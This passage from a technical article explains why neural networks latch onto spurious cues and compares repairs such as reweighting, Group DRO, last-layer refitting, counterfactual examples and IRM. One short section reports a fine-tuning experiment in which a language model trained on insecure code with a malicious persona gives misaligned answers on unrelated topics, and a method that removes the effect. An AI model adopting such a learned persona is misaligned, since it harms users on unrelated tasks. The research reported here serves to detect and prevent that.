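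If the exceptions are a fixed share of the data, the network may eventually learn XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed an idealised single neuron, in which the spurious cue stops growing once it contributes log-odds of ln((1−λ)/λ). For 5% exceptions that is ln 19, the same 2.94 that the background contributed for cows and camels. The XOR weight keeps growing, at a rate of 2λ(1−λ) × ln((1−λ)/λ), until it overtakes the spurious weight. The table applies their formula to an XOR weight that starts at 0.01. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate (the step size).

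| Share of exceptions | Growth rate of XOR weight | Time until it overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 13 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 404 |

With a hundredth as many exceptions, the neuron needs about 32 times as long. The absolute times are probably too short for a whole network. LaBonte and Muthukumar show a simulation with ten neurons and 10% exceptions in which the spurious cue stayed dominant throughout the run. When they raised the share of exceptions further, several neurons learned XOR around step 500 while others kept the spurious cue, so the network ended up with a separate set of neurons for each cue. *Complexity Matters* had already reported that a spurious cue persists after a network has learned the reliable one.

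These results bear on three repairs. Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, treats its mistakes as the exceptions, and gives them more weight in a second run. According to the theorem, the first run must last until the spurious cue dominates, because before then the model's mistakes may not be the exceptions. Discarding common examples raises λ, which slows the early growth of the spurious cue. Refitting only the last layer can work if some neurons have learned XOR, but there may be no such neurons when exceptions are extremely rare. These results come from a two-layer network with one cue of each kind, so they suggest what to try on a real network but don't guarantee that it will work.

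### How an easy cue uses up the gradient

The XOR weights stall because the network is already confident. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this kind of effect gradient starvation, and the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, shows how it comes about:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−m))

Here m is the log-odds the network assigns to the right answer. The slope of this curve has magnitude 1/(1 + e^m), which is the probability the network assigns to the wrong answer. Each example changes the weights in proportion to that probability, so an example the network already gets right with confidence barely changes them.

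In this version of the cow and camel example, the background matches the animal in 95% of the 2,000 photographs, but shape is now perfectly reliable. At the start, the network gives every photograph even odds, so each pushes it towards shape with a strength of 0.5, for a total of 1,000. Once the network has learned the background, with log-odds of 2.94, the 1,900 photographs with matching backgrounds push with a strength of 0.05 each and the 100 exceptions with 0.95 each, for a total of 95 + 95 = 190. The push towards shape has fallen by about four-fifths, although the network has learned nothing about shape. The background keeps its weight because the two groups push on it in opposite directions with equal strength.

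At a match rate of 99%, the same calculation gives a push of about 40. At 100%, no exceptions limit the background's weight, so it keeps growing. Once the background contributes log-odds of 10, the combined push from all 2,000 photographs is 0.09.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified network with cross-entropy loss when two features are coupled and differ in strength. It also discusses a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can drive its loss to zero by learning to read the arrows, and training then no longer pushes it to learn chess, even though the book contains everything it would need to do so.

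If confidence cuts off the gradient, penalizing confidence should restore it. The paper's repair, spectral decoupling, adds a term to the loss that grows with the square of the network's output. On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. A method that was given the group labels reached 87.8% worst-group accuracy.

The researchers also coloured handwritten digits so that the colour predicted the label in training but usually pointed to the wrong label in the test. On the test, a network trained normally scored 23.7%, one trained with spectral decoupling scored 68.4%, and one trained on grey digits scored 73.0%. The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned the colour, and it did as badly as the normally trained one on blank coloured images. But its predictions from colour were less confident, so the shape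 of a digit could outweigh the colour. The researchers tuned the settings for this experiment on the test data, which an engineer facing an unknown shift could not do.

### Large models that memorise the exceptions

Half of the remaining push towards shape, 95 out of 190, comes from the 100 exceptions. A large network can remove that half too by memorising those photographs individually. It can then classify every training example in the rare group correctly and still fail on new ones.

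In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing width on CelebA, weighting the examples so that each group counted equally. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. The widest networks made no mistakes in training but misclassified more than 60% of the worst group in testing, even though their average accuracy was better.

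Their explanation is that training favours the solution that has to memorise the fewest examples. In the original cow example, where shape was right 90% of the time, a model that follows shape has to memorise 200 exceptions out of 2,000 photographs, while a model that follows the background has to memorise 100. A network that can fit every photograph either way therefore has less to memorise if it follows the background.

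If this account is right, making the rare group count more should fail in a large network, and discarding common examples should work. Once a linear model can fit every example, gradient descent heads towards the max-margin rule, the one with the smallest weights that still gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This rule stays the same however much each example counts. Discarding examples changes it, because with 50 photographs from each of the four groups, a rule based on background has 100 exceptions and one based on shape has only about 20. When Sagawa and colleagues cut the CelebA data to 3.4% in this way, a large network's worst-group error fell to 15.1%, with an average error of 11.1%.

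Puli and colleagues later found that a model does not need more weights than examples to rely on a spurious cue. They trained a linear model with 300 weights on 1,000 examples, in which one cue was always right and a spurious cue, ten times larger in scale, was right 90% of the time. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on a test where the spurious cue was usually wrong. It had used the spurious cue for most examples and fitted the rest with random noise. Puli and colleagues trace this to the max-margin rule, which allows some examples to have much higher scores than others. They prove that, in the same setting, a rule that gives every example an equal score can use only the perfect cue. They therefore repair the failure with a loss that starts to rise again once an example's score passes a threshold.

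In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) made memorisation impossible by removing the random detail that distinguishes one example from another. The model then learned the spurious cue first and the reliable one afterwards. When they put the detail back, the model memorised the exceptions to the spurious cue and did not go on to learn the reliable one. Their repair predicts each example using models that were not trained on it, so that memorisation cannot hide a failure, and shifts training towards the badly predicted examples. On CelebA, when group labels were used to choose the final model, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 90.5%. On a collection of online comments, with no group labels, it rose only from 67.2% to 68.1%.

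Memorisation is not always the cause, since the XOR network fails without it. An engineer can get a first indication by comparing training and test accuracy on the rare group. If accuracy is high in training but low in testing, the network has memorised the exceptions. If it is low in both, the network has not fitted the exceptions, so memorisation cannot explain most of the failure.

### Why a network uses a cue it does not need

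Suppose the shape feature is +1 for every cow and −1 for every camel, and the background feature is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The max-margin rule then gives the background no weight, however strongly it correlates with the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why real classifiers still rely on the spurious cue even when the reliable one is perfect and just as simple.

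Nagarajan and colleagues answer that real examples vary in difficulty. In a large collection, some animals are hard to make out, and a rule needs larger weights to give them a score of 1. They measured the required weights on standard image collections and found that the weights grow with the number of examples. The common group is larger, so it contains harder cases than the rare group.

Suppose the least clear cow on grass has a shape reading of 0.25, every cow on sand has a reading of 1, and the camels mirror this. Shape alone separates all the animals, but it needs a weight of 4 to give the unclear cow a score of 1. With a weight of 1.6 on shape and 0.6 on background, the unclear cow on grass scores 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.6 = 1, and a cow on sand scores 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. The overall size of these weights is √(1.6² + 0.6²), or about 1.7, which is smaller than 4, so the max-margin rule uses the background.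 If the unclear cow walks onto sand, its score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the model labels it a camel.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. They prove that the weight on the background is at least 1 − 2√r when the background takes the value ±1. Here r is the size of the weights needed to separate the rare group by shape, divided by the size needed for all the data. If r is 0.01, the weight on the background is at least 0.8.

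They also describe a statistical skew, which comes from how often each group appears. The first steps of gradient descent follow the average example, so they pick up the correlation. Later steps gradually remove it, but the ratio of the spurious part to the reliable part may shrink only as fast as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Increasing training from a thousand steps to a million would then only halve the ratio. To isolate this effect, the researchers started with data in which the spurious cue was uncorrelated with the label. They then copied the examples where the cue and label agreed until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Copies add no harder cases, so the geometry was unchanged, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the spurious cue.

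Copying the rare examples, or giving them more weight, evens out the frequencies, which should help with the statistical skew. It doesn't change the geometric skew, because a copied photograph is no harder to fit than the original. Engineers need new and varied photographs of the rare group, or fewer of the common one, to reduce the geometric skew.

### Learned but underweighted, or never learned

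An engineer can seldom tell which of these mechanisms produced a particular failure, and may not need to. The choice of repair depends more on whether the network learned the reliable cue but gives it too little weight, or never learned it.

A linear probe can help explain why training settled on the correlation. Suppose a network misclassifies all 50 cows on sand. The engineer collects new photographs of each animal, half on grass and half on sand, runs them through the unchanged network, and records the numbers that reach its last layer. A simple linear classifier is then trained to predict the animal from those numbers. If it correctly classifies 90% of a further set of cows on sand, the network had encoded shape, but its last layer gave shape too little weight. If it gets only about half right, the information is missing or is in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. The backgrounds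 have to be balanced because otherwise the probe could rely on them too. It is useful to run the same test on an untrained network, since even random weights pass on some information about the image.

If the probe succeeds, refitting the last layer is likely to work too, because the two operations are nearly the same. Otherwise, the layers below have to change, which requires different data or a different training method.

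Probes have often recovered the reliable cue. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that on coloured digits a probe came close to the best possible accuracy, even for networks that had scored 0% on their worst group. The probes did worse when the spurious cue was right in every training example and far simpler than the reliable one, but even then the networks had kept some information about the reliable cue. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) compared ordinary training with a method that minimises the loss on the worst group. The second method gave much better classifiers, but refitting the last layer of both made them perform about equally well. On those data sets, ordinary training had learned the reliable cue about as well as the specialised method had.

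The XOR theorem describes the opposite outcome, in which the model hardly learns the reliable cue. The results are compatible because the theorem assumes that exceptions become vanishingly rare and that the reliable cue is the more complex one.

Some researchers have looked for where a network stores a shortcut, since a shortcut confined to a few neurons would be easy to remove. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) switched off up to three neurons in a network that sorted land birds from water birds. This changed training accuracy by as much as 12 percentage points on the rare groups, but by at most 2.2 points on the common groups. Test accuracy stayed relatively stable, which suggests that these neurons held memorised examples. Memorisation accounts for only part of the failure, however, because the network got most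 land birds on water wrong even in training, where its accuracy on them was 48%, compared with 36% in testing.

The shortcut seems to be more spread out. Tsoy (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained networks on data with and without a spurious correlation and measured how much each layer contributed to the loss of accuracy. No single layer accounted for the loss. The early layers mainly encoded the spurious cue, and the later ones mainly lost information about the reliable cue. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) scored individual neurons by how much they depended on spurious cues and found that these cues were only partly separated from other features, to a degree that varied with the architecture. Tsoy concludes that a general repair will be hard to design and that engineers should expect to tailor the method to each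 data set and network.

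## Repairing the data and the training when the cue is known

Once engineers know that a model relies on the background, they can label the background of every photograph and sort them into four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on sand and camels on grass. Most repairs for a known cue start from these group labels. Some change how much each group counts in training, some alter the network's internal features, and others create examples missing from the data.

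### Rebalancing the groups

The simplest repair makes the cue useless as a predictor. In the original cow example, each common group has 950 photographs and each rare group has 50. An engineer can discard common photographs until every group has 50, show each rare photograph 19 times as often, or multiply its loss by 19. The weighted version minimises

sum over all examples of loss ÷ (size of the example's group)

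All three versions make grass and sand equally likely behind either animal.

The difference appears where the cues conflict. Among photographs with a camel-like shape on grass, the data contain 95 cows and 45 camels, so the best answer was "cow". These camels belong to a rare group, so each now counts 19 times, for a total of 855. The best answer becomes "camel", with odds of 9 to 1, the same as shape alone gives.

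A large network can still memorise the rare photographs, which is why discarding worked better than weighting in the CelebA experiments. But discarding leaves only 200 of the 2,000 photographs.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, found that rebalancing alone can greatly improve performance. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, using images chosen so that the patient's sex predicted the diagnosis in 95% of cases. On test images with the opposite pattern, ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Showing the networks the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis more often during training raised it to 0.84.

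They also tried to separate the features used for the diagnosis from those that encode sex, by adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ × dependence between the two sets of features

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Distance correlation, one measure of dependence, is zero only when the two sets are statistically independent. With this penalty alone, the AUC on the reversed X-rays was 0.49. Adding rebalancing raised it to 0.85, hardly better than rebalancing alone. On retinal scans with an artificial noise pattern as the cue, the combination reached 0.98, compared with 0.90 for rebalancing alone.

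Rebalancing left some information about the cue in the network. A simple classifier could still predict a patient's sex from the diagnostic features with 67% accuracy, compared with 85% after ordinary training and 54% after the combined repair.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, adjusts the weights during training instead of fixing them in advance. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, look for the rule h with the smallest value of

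the largest, over all groups g, of the average loss of h on group g

The training program keeps a weight q for each group, and the weights add up to 1. It repeats four steps:

1. Take an example and compute its loss.
2. Multiply the weight of its group by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the network by gradient descent, with the gradient multiplied by the group's weight.

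Suppose the network follows the background with 95% confidence. Its loss is −ln 0.95 = 0.05 on the common groups and −ln 0.05 = 3.00 on the rare ones. The four weights start at 0.25. If η is 0.1 and the losses stay the same, ten updates per group make each rare weight e^(0.1 × 10 × 2.94) = 19 times as large as each common one. The rare groups then have weights of 0.475 each and the common groups 0.025 each, the reverse of their shares in the data. In real training, the network improves on the rare groups, so their losses fall and their weights stop growing.

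Group DRO has little to correct in a network that fits every training example, because no group has much training loss left. On CelebA, such a network reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group with group DRO, the same as with ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the network from fitting the data perfectly, either by stopping early or by using a much stronger penalty on large weights. With the stronger penalty, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 86.7%. Ordinary training with the same penalty reached only 37.8%, so the penalty did not help by itself.

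Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. To allow for this, the researchers added C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant they tuned. On Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

Fixed weights perform nearly as well as Group DRO on some tasks. With settings tuned for each method, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with fixed weights and 91.4% with Group DRO. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, fixed weights scored 64.8%, below the 66.4% of ordinary training, while Group DRO scored 77.7%. Some groups are harder to fit than others, and weights based only on group size don't reflect that.

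### Training twice

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a first network's mistakes instead. It trains a second network on data in which each example the first one misclassified appears several times.

A first network that classifies by background gets the 100 cows on sand and camels on grass wrong. Including each of these images 19 times in the second run balances the groups without anyone labelling the backgrounds. In real datasets, the first network's mistakes also include examples from other groups. On Waterbirds, the mistakes included 87.5% of the water birds on land, the worst group, but these birds made up only 19.1% of the mistakes. That was still far above their 1.2% share of the training data.

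Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.6% to 86.7%. Across two image and two text tasks, the method closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO. On Waterbirds, a first run of 40 to 60 passes through the data worked well, while shorter and longer runs gave a less informative set of mistakes.

### Changing the features or the layer that reads them

Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the network's last layer, which computes a score w·z + b, where z is the list of features from the layers below. An engineer freezes those lower layers, collects an equal number of examples from each group, and trains w and b on them. Like the linear probe, this method can succeed only if the frozen layers have learned the reliable cue.

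The examples used to retrain the classifier should be new to the network, which may otherwise have memorised them already. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) trains the features on one part of the data and the classifier on another. This method compared favourably with Group DRO and Just Train Twice on image and text benchmarks.

Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC, is a family of methods that target the cue inside the network. The engineer picks a layer and compares its features for images with and without the cue. All the images come from one class, since otherwise the comparison would also pick up the difference between cows and camels. For a cue that is either present or absent, the direction v can be the average features with the cue minus the average features without it, scaled to length 1. The projective version, P-ClArC, then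 replaces the features a of every image with

a − [v·(a − z)] v

where z is the average for images without the cue. Every image now has the same value along v, so later layers cannot use it to tell images apart.

With two features, shape and background, let a = (0.8, 1.0) and z = (0.5, −1.0). If the cue direction v is (0, 1), the projection gives (0.8, −1.0), which changes the background and preserves the shape. If v is instead estimated as (0.6, 0.8), the result is about (−0.27, −0.42), which also flips the sign of the shape value. The method therefore requires an accurate direction and a network that stores the cue separately from the features needed for the task. A later version, RR-ClArC, keeps the features but adds a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the square of the output's slope along v. Training with this penalty makes the output less sensitive to the cue.

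### Adding counterfactual examples

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) produces the missing examples. A generative model makes a small, realistic change to a training image, just enough to change the classifier's answer. A teacher, normally a human expert, then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. For example, the classifier may label a cow "camel" once the grass around it is changed to sand. The teacher still sees a cow, so CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with the label "cow" and trains the classifier on the enlarged set. If the edit has turned the cow into a camel, CFKD discards the image.

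The engineer does not need group labels and does not have to name the cue. The method can also work when the rare groups are empty, which leaves the other repairs with nothing to balance. But it needs a good image generator and a teacher who can judge the generated images.

### A test with eight rare images

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared these repairs under much harder conditions than the original papers had used. Their *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* covers five image collections, each with two classes and one known cue:

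- Squares contains artificial images of a small square. The class depends on the brightness of the square, and the cue is the brightness of the background.
- CelebA Smiling adds a watermark to portraits, and its opacity is the cue.
- CelebA Blond has hair colour as the class and gender as the cue.
- Camelyon17 consists of microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer, and the cue is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
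- Follicles asks how mature an ovarian follicle is. The cue is its size, which is not a valid criterion.

The researchers made two versions of each collection except Follicles. In the symmetric version, the cue matches the class in 98% of images. In the asymmetric version, the cue is evenly split in one class and has its rare value in 2% of the other. Each version has 800 training images and 200 validation images, which engineers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. A rare group therefore has eight images in training and two in validation. The researchers kept the natural proportions of Follicles, where the smallest group has 93 of the 1,205 training images.

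For each data set, Delzer and Bender trained one network from random starting weights and applied every repair to it. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images, in per cent. For these results, the methods that need group labels had correct ones.

| Data set | Before repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
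| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
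| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |

CFKD did best overall, with the highest accuracy averaged over the four groups on six of the nine data sets. On symmetric Squares it nearly removed the shortcut, while refitting the last layer changed almost nothing. But on asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%. The researchers could not find out why CFKD failed there, because judging an artificial tissue image takes expert knowledge. Even with the best method for each data set, chosen in hindsight, worst-group accuracy exceeded 80% on only three of the nine.

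The comparison put refitting at a disadvantage. Refitting's inventors recommend using data the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender held none back, so that every method would start from the same network and the same images. On every data set except Follicles, refitting used 32 training images, eight per group. The network usually already classified all of them correctly, which left almost no loss to learn from. On Follicles, refitting used 372 images, of which the network initially classified 81.6% correctly, and refitting achieved the best worst-group result.

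Delzer and Bender also suspect that retraining only the last layer is too little to correct for a simple cue such as background brightness. Their results count against this as the main explanation, because their version of CFKD also retrained only the last layer. On symmetric Squares, both methods started from the same network and differed mainly in their supply of new images, yet CFKD reached 88.3% and the other method 4.8%.

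CFKD had an advantage because its teacher, a network standing in for a human expert, was trained on balanced data and so had learned from many more rare cases than the other methods could use. A human teacher would have to judge up to 4,000 pictures, with four edited pictures for each of 1,000 images. Bender also co-invented CFKD, so a replication by another group would be valuable. The results come from small data sets and a single network architecture.

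### Why labels and rare validation images are the bottleneck

Most of these repairs require someone to record the cue for each image, which is easy for a watermark and much harder for a subtle colour cast. Delzer and Bender tried to automate this labelling with SpRAy, which groups similar heat maps, but obtained usable labels for only five of the nine data sets. In one rare group, 20% of the labels were right. For text, the short programs that Ravuru and Srivastava use to detect cues can also supply group labels, if a short program can express the cue.

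Even a method that trains without group labels usually needs them in validation. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings for Just Train Twice by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Ordinary training with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy did better on both datasets. Relying on the shortcut raises average accuracy, so choosing settings by that measure tends to preserve the shortcut.

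The labelled validation set can be small, as long as it contains enough rare cases. A tenth of the usual Waterbirds set, 119 images, still gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%, but with half as many images it dropped to 76.0%.

Two validation images per rare group are far too few to show whether a repair worked. A repaired model that still recognises only 30% of a rare group has a 9% chance of getting both images right. If an engineer tries 20 such models and their results are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. In practice the models' results are correlated, so the exact figure will differ, but trying more models still makes a perfect score by chance more likely.

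In the study, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% on symmetric CelebA Smiling with correct group labels and 40.8% with the faulty automatic ones. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to choosing models with only two validation images per rare group. RR-ClArC had the same problem on that data set. With automatic labels, one of its 20 best candidates in validation would have done about as well as the model chosen with correct labels, but a worse candidate scored higher in validation and was chosen.

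If a rare group makes up 1% of the data, an engineer who wants 100 more examples of it has to check about 10,000 random images. It often takes less work to look for the rare cases on purpose, for example by asking the second hospital for images of healthy tissue.

### Repairs without group labels

Several methods from 2026 try to avoid this work. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, assumes that a fully trained network classifies common examples by a shared rule but fits the exceptions one by one, so predictions for the exceptions should change more easily when the input is disturbed. Kumar applies a fixed disturbance to every training input, treats the examples whose predicted label changes as the likely exceptions, and rebalances the data accordingly. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the same rebalancing used the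 true group labels. The procedure achieved about four-fifths of the gain possible with group labels, without using them at any stage.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, score the difficulty of the reliable and the spurious features separately, and use the scores to select training examples. They report that ordinary training on the selected examples, sometimes only 10% of the data, beats specialised methods. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, divide each class into likely groups by looking for agreement between several representations of the data. They report better worst-group accuracy on seven benchmarks, including speech and medical images. They also point out that the attribute people label may not be the one the model uses.

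*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) studies language models during fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model to a task. In one experiment, the task is to write insecure code, and the examples also carry the persona of someone with bad intentions. A model that learns the persona along with the task gives harmful answers on unrelated topics.

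Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way and finds the strongest single pattern in how each adapted weight matrix changed. Two vectors of length 1, u and v, describe this pattern. The program then discards the first result and fine-tunes again from the start, subtracting the pattern from every gradient matrix G:

new G = G − (uᵀGv) uvᵀ

The model can keep whatever it already knew along this pattern, but fine-tuning cannot strengthen it.

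This method provably finds the spurious factor if the factor pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, the task spreads its influence over many directions, and the factor's average push is much stronger than the task's. If the task produces the strongest pattern, the method may remove part of the task's influence, so Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that a domain expert inspect the pattern first.

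In the insecure-code experiment, GRASP reduced the share of misaligned answers to general questions from 59.1% to 0%, or from 4.0% to 0% when incoherent answers were excluded. The model still wrote insecure code in 92.3% of test cases, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. GRASP was less effective for a model fine-tuned on financial advice from Reddit that overrepresented right-leaning posts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP it rose to 0.397, so about 45% of the increase remained. The researchers did not test image classifiers.

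All these methods replace labels with an assumption about how a shortcut behaves, for example that exceptions are fragile or that the spurious pattern is the strongest. An engineer still needs some labelled cases to check whether the assumption holds. In the GRASP experiments, the researchers knew which unwanted behaviour to measure.

### Whether well-tuned ordinary training does as well

Some researchers doubt that specialised repairs are worth the effort. Delzer and Bender cite several independent benchmarks with mixed results, including one by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021). In these benchmarks, ordinary training sometimes matched or outperformed the leading methods.

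The choice of baseline matters when judging improvements on Waterbirds. Ordinary training reaches a worst-group accuracy of 57.3% in Kumar's paper, 63.7% in the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, and 72.6% in the one by Liu and colleagues. The experiments differ in their details, but the 15-point gap between the lowest and highest baselines is as large as many reported improvements.

Balancing the classes can also help a lot, and it requires no knowledge of the cue. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites earlier work in which ordinary training on balanced classes improved results across groups. Liu and colleagues note that on a collection of online comments, balancing the labels did about as well as Group DRO. Balancing helps when one class is scarce, as blond portraits are in CelebA, but it would not change the cow and camel data, where the classes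 are already the same size.

However, tuning has not closed the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO when the cue is strong and the groups are known. Sagawa and colleagues searched over penalties and stopping times for both methods and chose the settings by worst-group accuracy. Ordinary training still scored almost 28 points lower on Waterbirds.

The strength of the correlation may explain part of the disagreement. Müller and Berens varied it and found that no repair helped substantially on handwritten digits until the cue matched the label in more than 85% of cases. On chest X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. The cow example has a similar threshold, at 90%. A benchmark with moderate correlations will therefore tend to favour ordinary training.

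### When repair succeeds

The best results come from data with enough varied examples of the rare groups. Waterbirds has only 56 training images of water birds on land, yet Group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy on its worst group. The networks in that study had been pretrained on other photographs, whereas Delzer and Bender's networks started from random weights and saw eight images per rare group. The two studies differ in too many ways to establish how many rare examples are needed, but they suggest that a pretrained network needs fewer.

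An engineer with a known cue can begin with rebalancing, which takes little work and provides a baseline for more complicated methods. If a linear probe succeeds, the engineer can next refit the last layer on new, balanced data. If the probe fails and group labels exist, Group DRO with strong regularisation is a reasonable choice. A separate test set should contain enough rare cases to measure the result and should vary other suspected cues, since a repair can make the model rely more on another shortcut.

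Reweighting the training data cannot help if they contain no pictures of cows on sand. Someone then has to generate or take such pictures.

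## Training for causes instead of correlations

Most of the repairs described so far need a named cue, labelled groups or an assumption about how shortcuts behave. A more ambitious approach is to train a model to rely on causes, in the hope that it will keep working when conditions change. If a photographer moves to the coast, more of their pictures will show cows on sand, but the cows will look the same. A model that relied only on relationships that stay the same, such as the one between a cow's appearance and the label "cow", would not need anyone to list the cues that might fail.

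Some researchers look for predictions that hold equally well in several environments. An environment is data collected under one set of conditions, such as at one hospital. Other researchers try to recover the hidden causes behind the data.

### Rules that hold in every environment

Arjovsky and colleagues explain the idea with three quantities, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Y equals X₁ plus random noise of variance σ², and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from the other two is

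predicted Y = [1/(σ² + 1)] × X₁ + [σ²/(σ² + 1)] × X₂

The weights on X₁ and X₂ are 0.09 and 0.91 in an environment where σ² is 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 in one where it is 20. Ordinary training on the pooled data therefore produces a model that relies almost entirely on X₂, an effect of Y. If the instrument that records X₂ later breaks and always shows zero, the model's predictions become useless. The rule "Y equals X₁" is less accurate in training, but its weight is 1 in both environments and the broken instrument does not affect it. In models of this kind, a predictor is invariant across all permitted interventions if and only if it uses just the direct causes of Y. The permitted interventions exclude any that change how Y depends, on average, on those causes.

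A photograph does not come with separate columns for X₁ and X₂, so the model has to find the stable features itself. Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) divides the model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. Training looks for the Φ and w that

minimise the sum over environments e of loss_e(w, Φ), on condition that w is the best possible classifier on the features Φ in every environment e

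Here loss_e is the average loss in environment e. If Φ keeps the background, and the background predicts the label more reliably in one country than in another, the best classifier differs between the two countries, so the condition excludes this Φ. IRM needs a record of which environment each example came from but, unlike Group DRO, doesn't need labels for the cue.

Checking the condition exactly would mean solving a separate training problem in every environment for each candidate Φ. In the practical version, Φ outputs the log-odds directly, a fixed number w = 1 multiplies them, and a penalty replaces the condition. Training then minimises

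the sum over e of [loss_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of loss_e(w × Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²]

A slope of zero means that scaling all the outputs up or down slightly would not lower the loss in that environment. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. The task was to tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but they flipped 25% of the labels at random, so even a model that recognised every digit would be right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

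As with the two countries in the cow example, the pooled match rate is 85%, so a colour-only rule calibrated to the pooled data outputs log-odds of 1.73. The slope in its penalty is the log-odds times the gap between the predicted probability and the actual accuracy. The slope is 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) = 0.087 in the first environment and 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.087 in the second, and the squares sum to 0.015. A digit-only rule predicts with 75% probability and is right 75% of the time in both environments, so its penalty is zero. Its cross-entropy, summed over the two environments, is 1.12, compared with 0.85 for the colour rule. The digit rule therefore has a lower total loss than this colour rule only if λ is greater than about 19.

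| Method | Accuracy in training (%) | Accuracy in the test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible rule without colour | 75 | 75 |

Compared with standard training, IRM lowered training accuracy by about 17 percentage points and raised test accuracy by about 50. Its test result was within about six points of the accuracy of a network with no access to colour.

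### Cues that never vary

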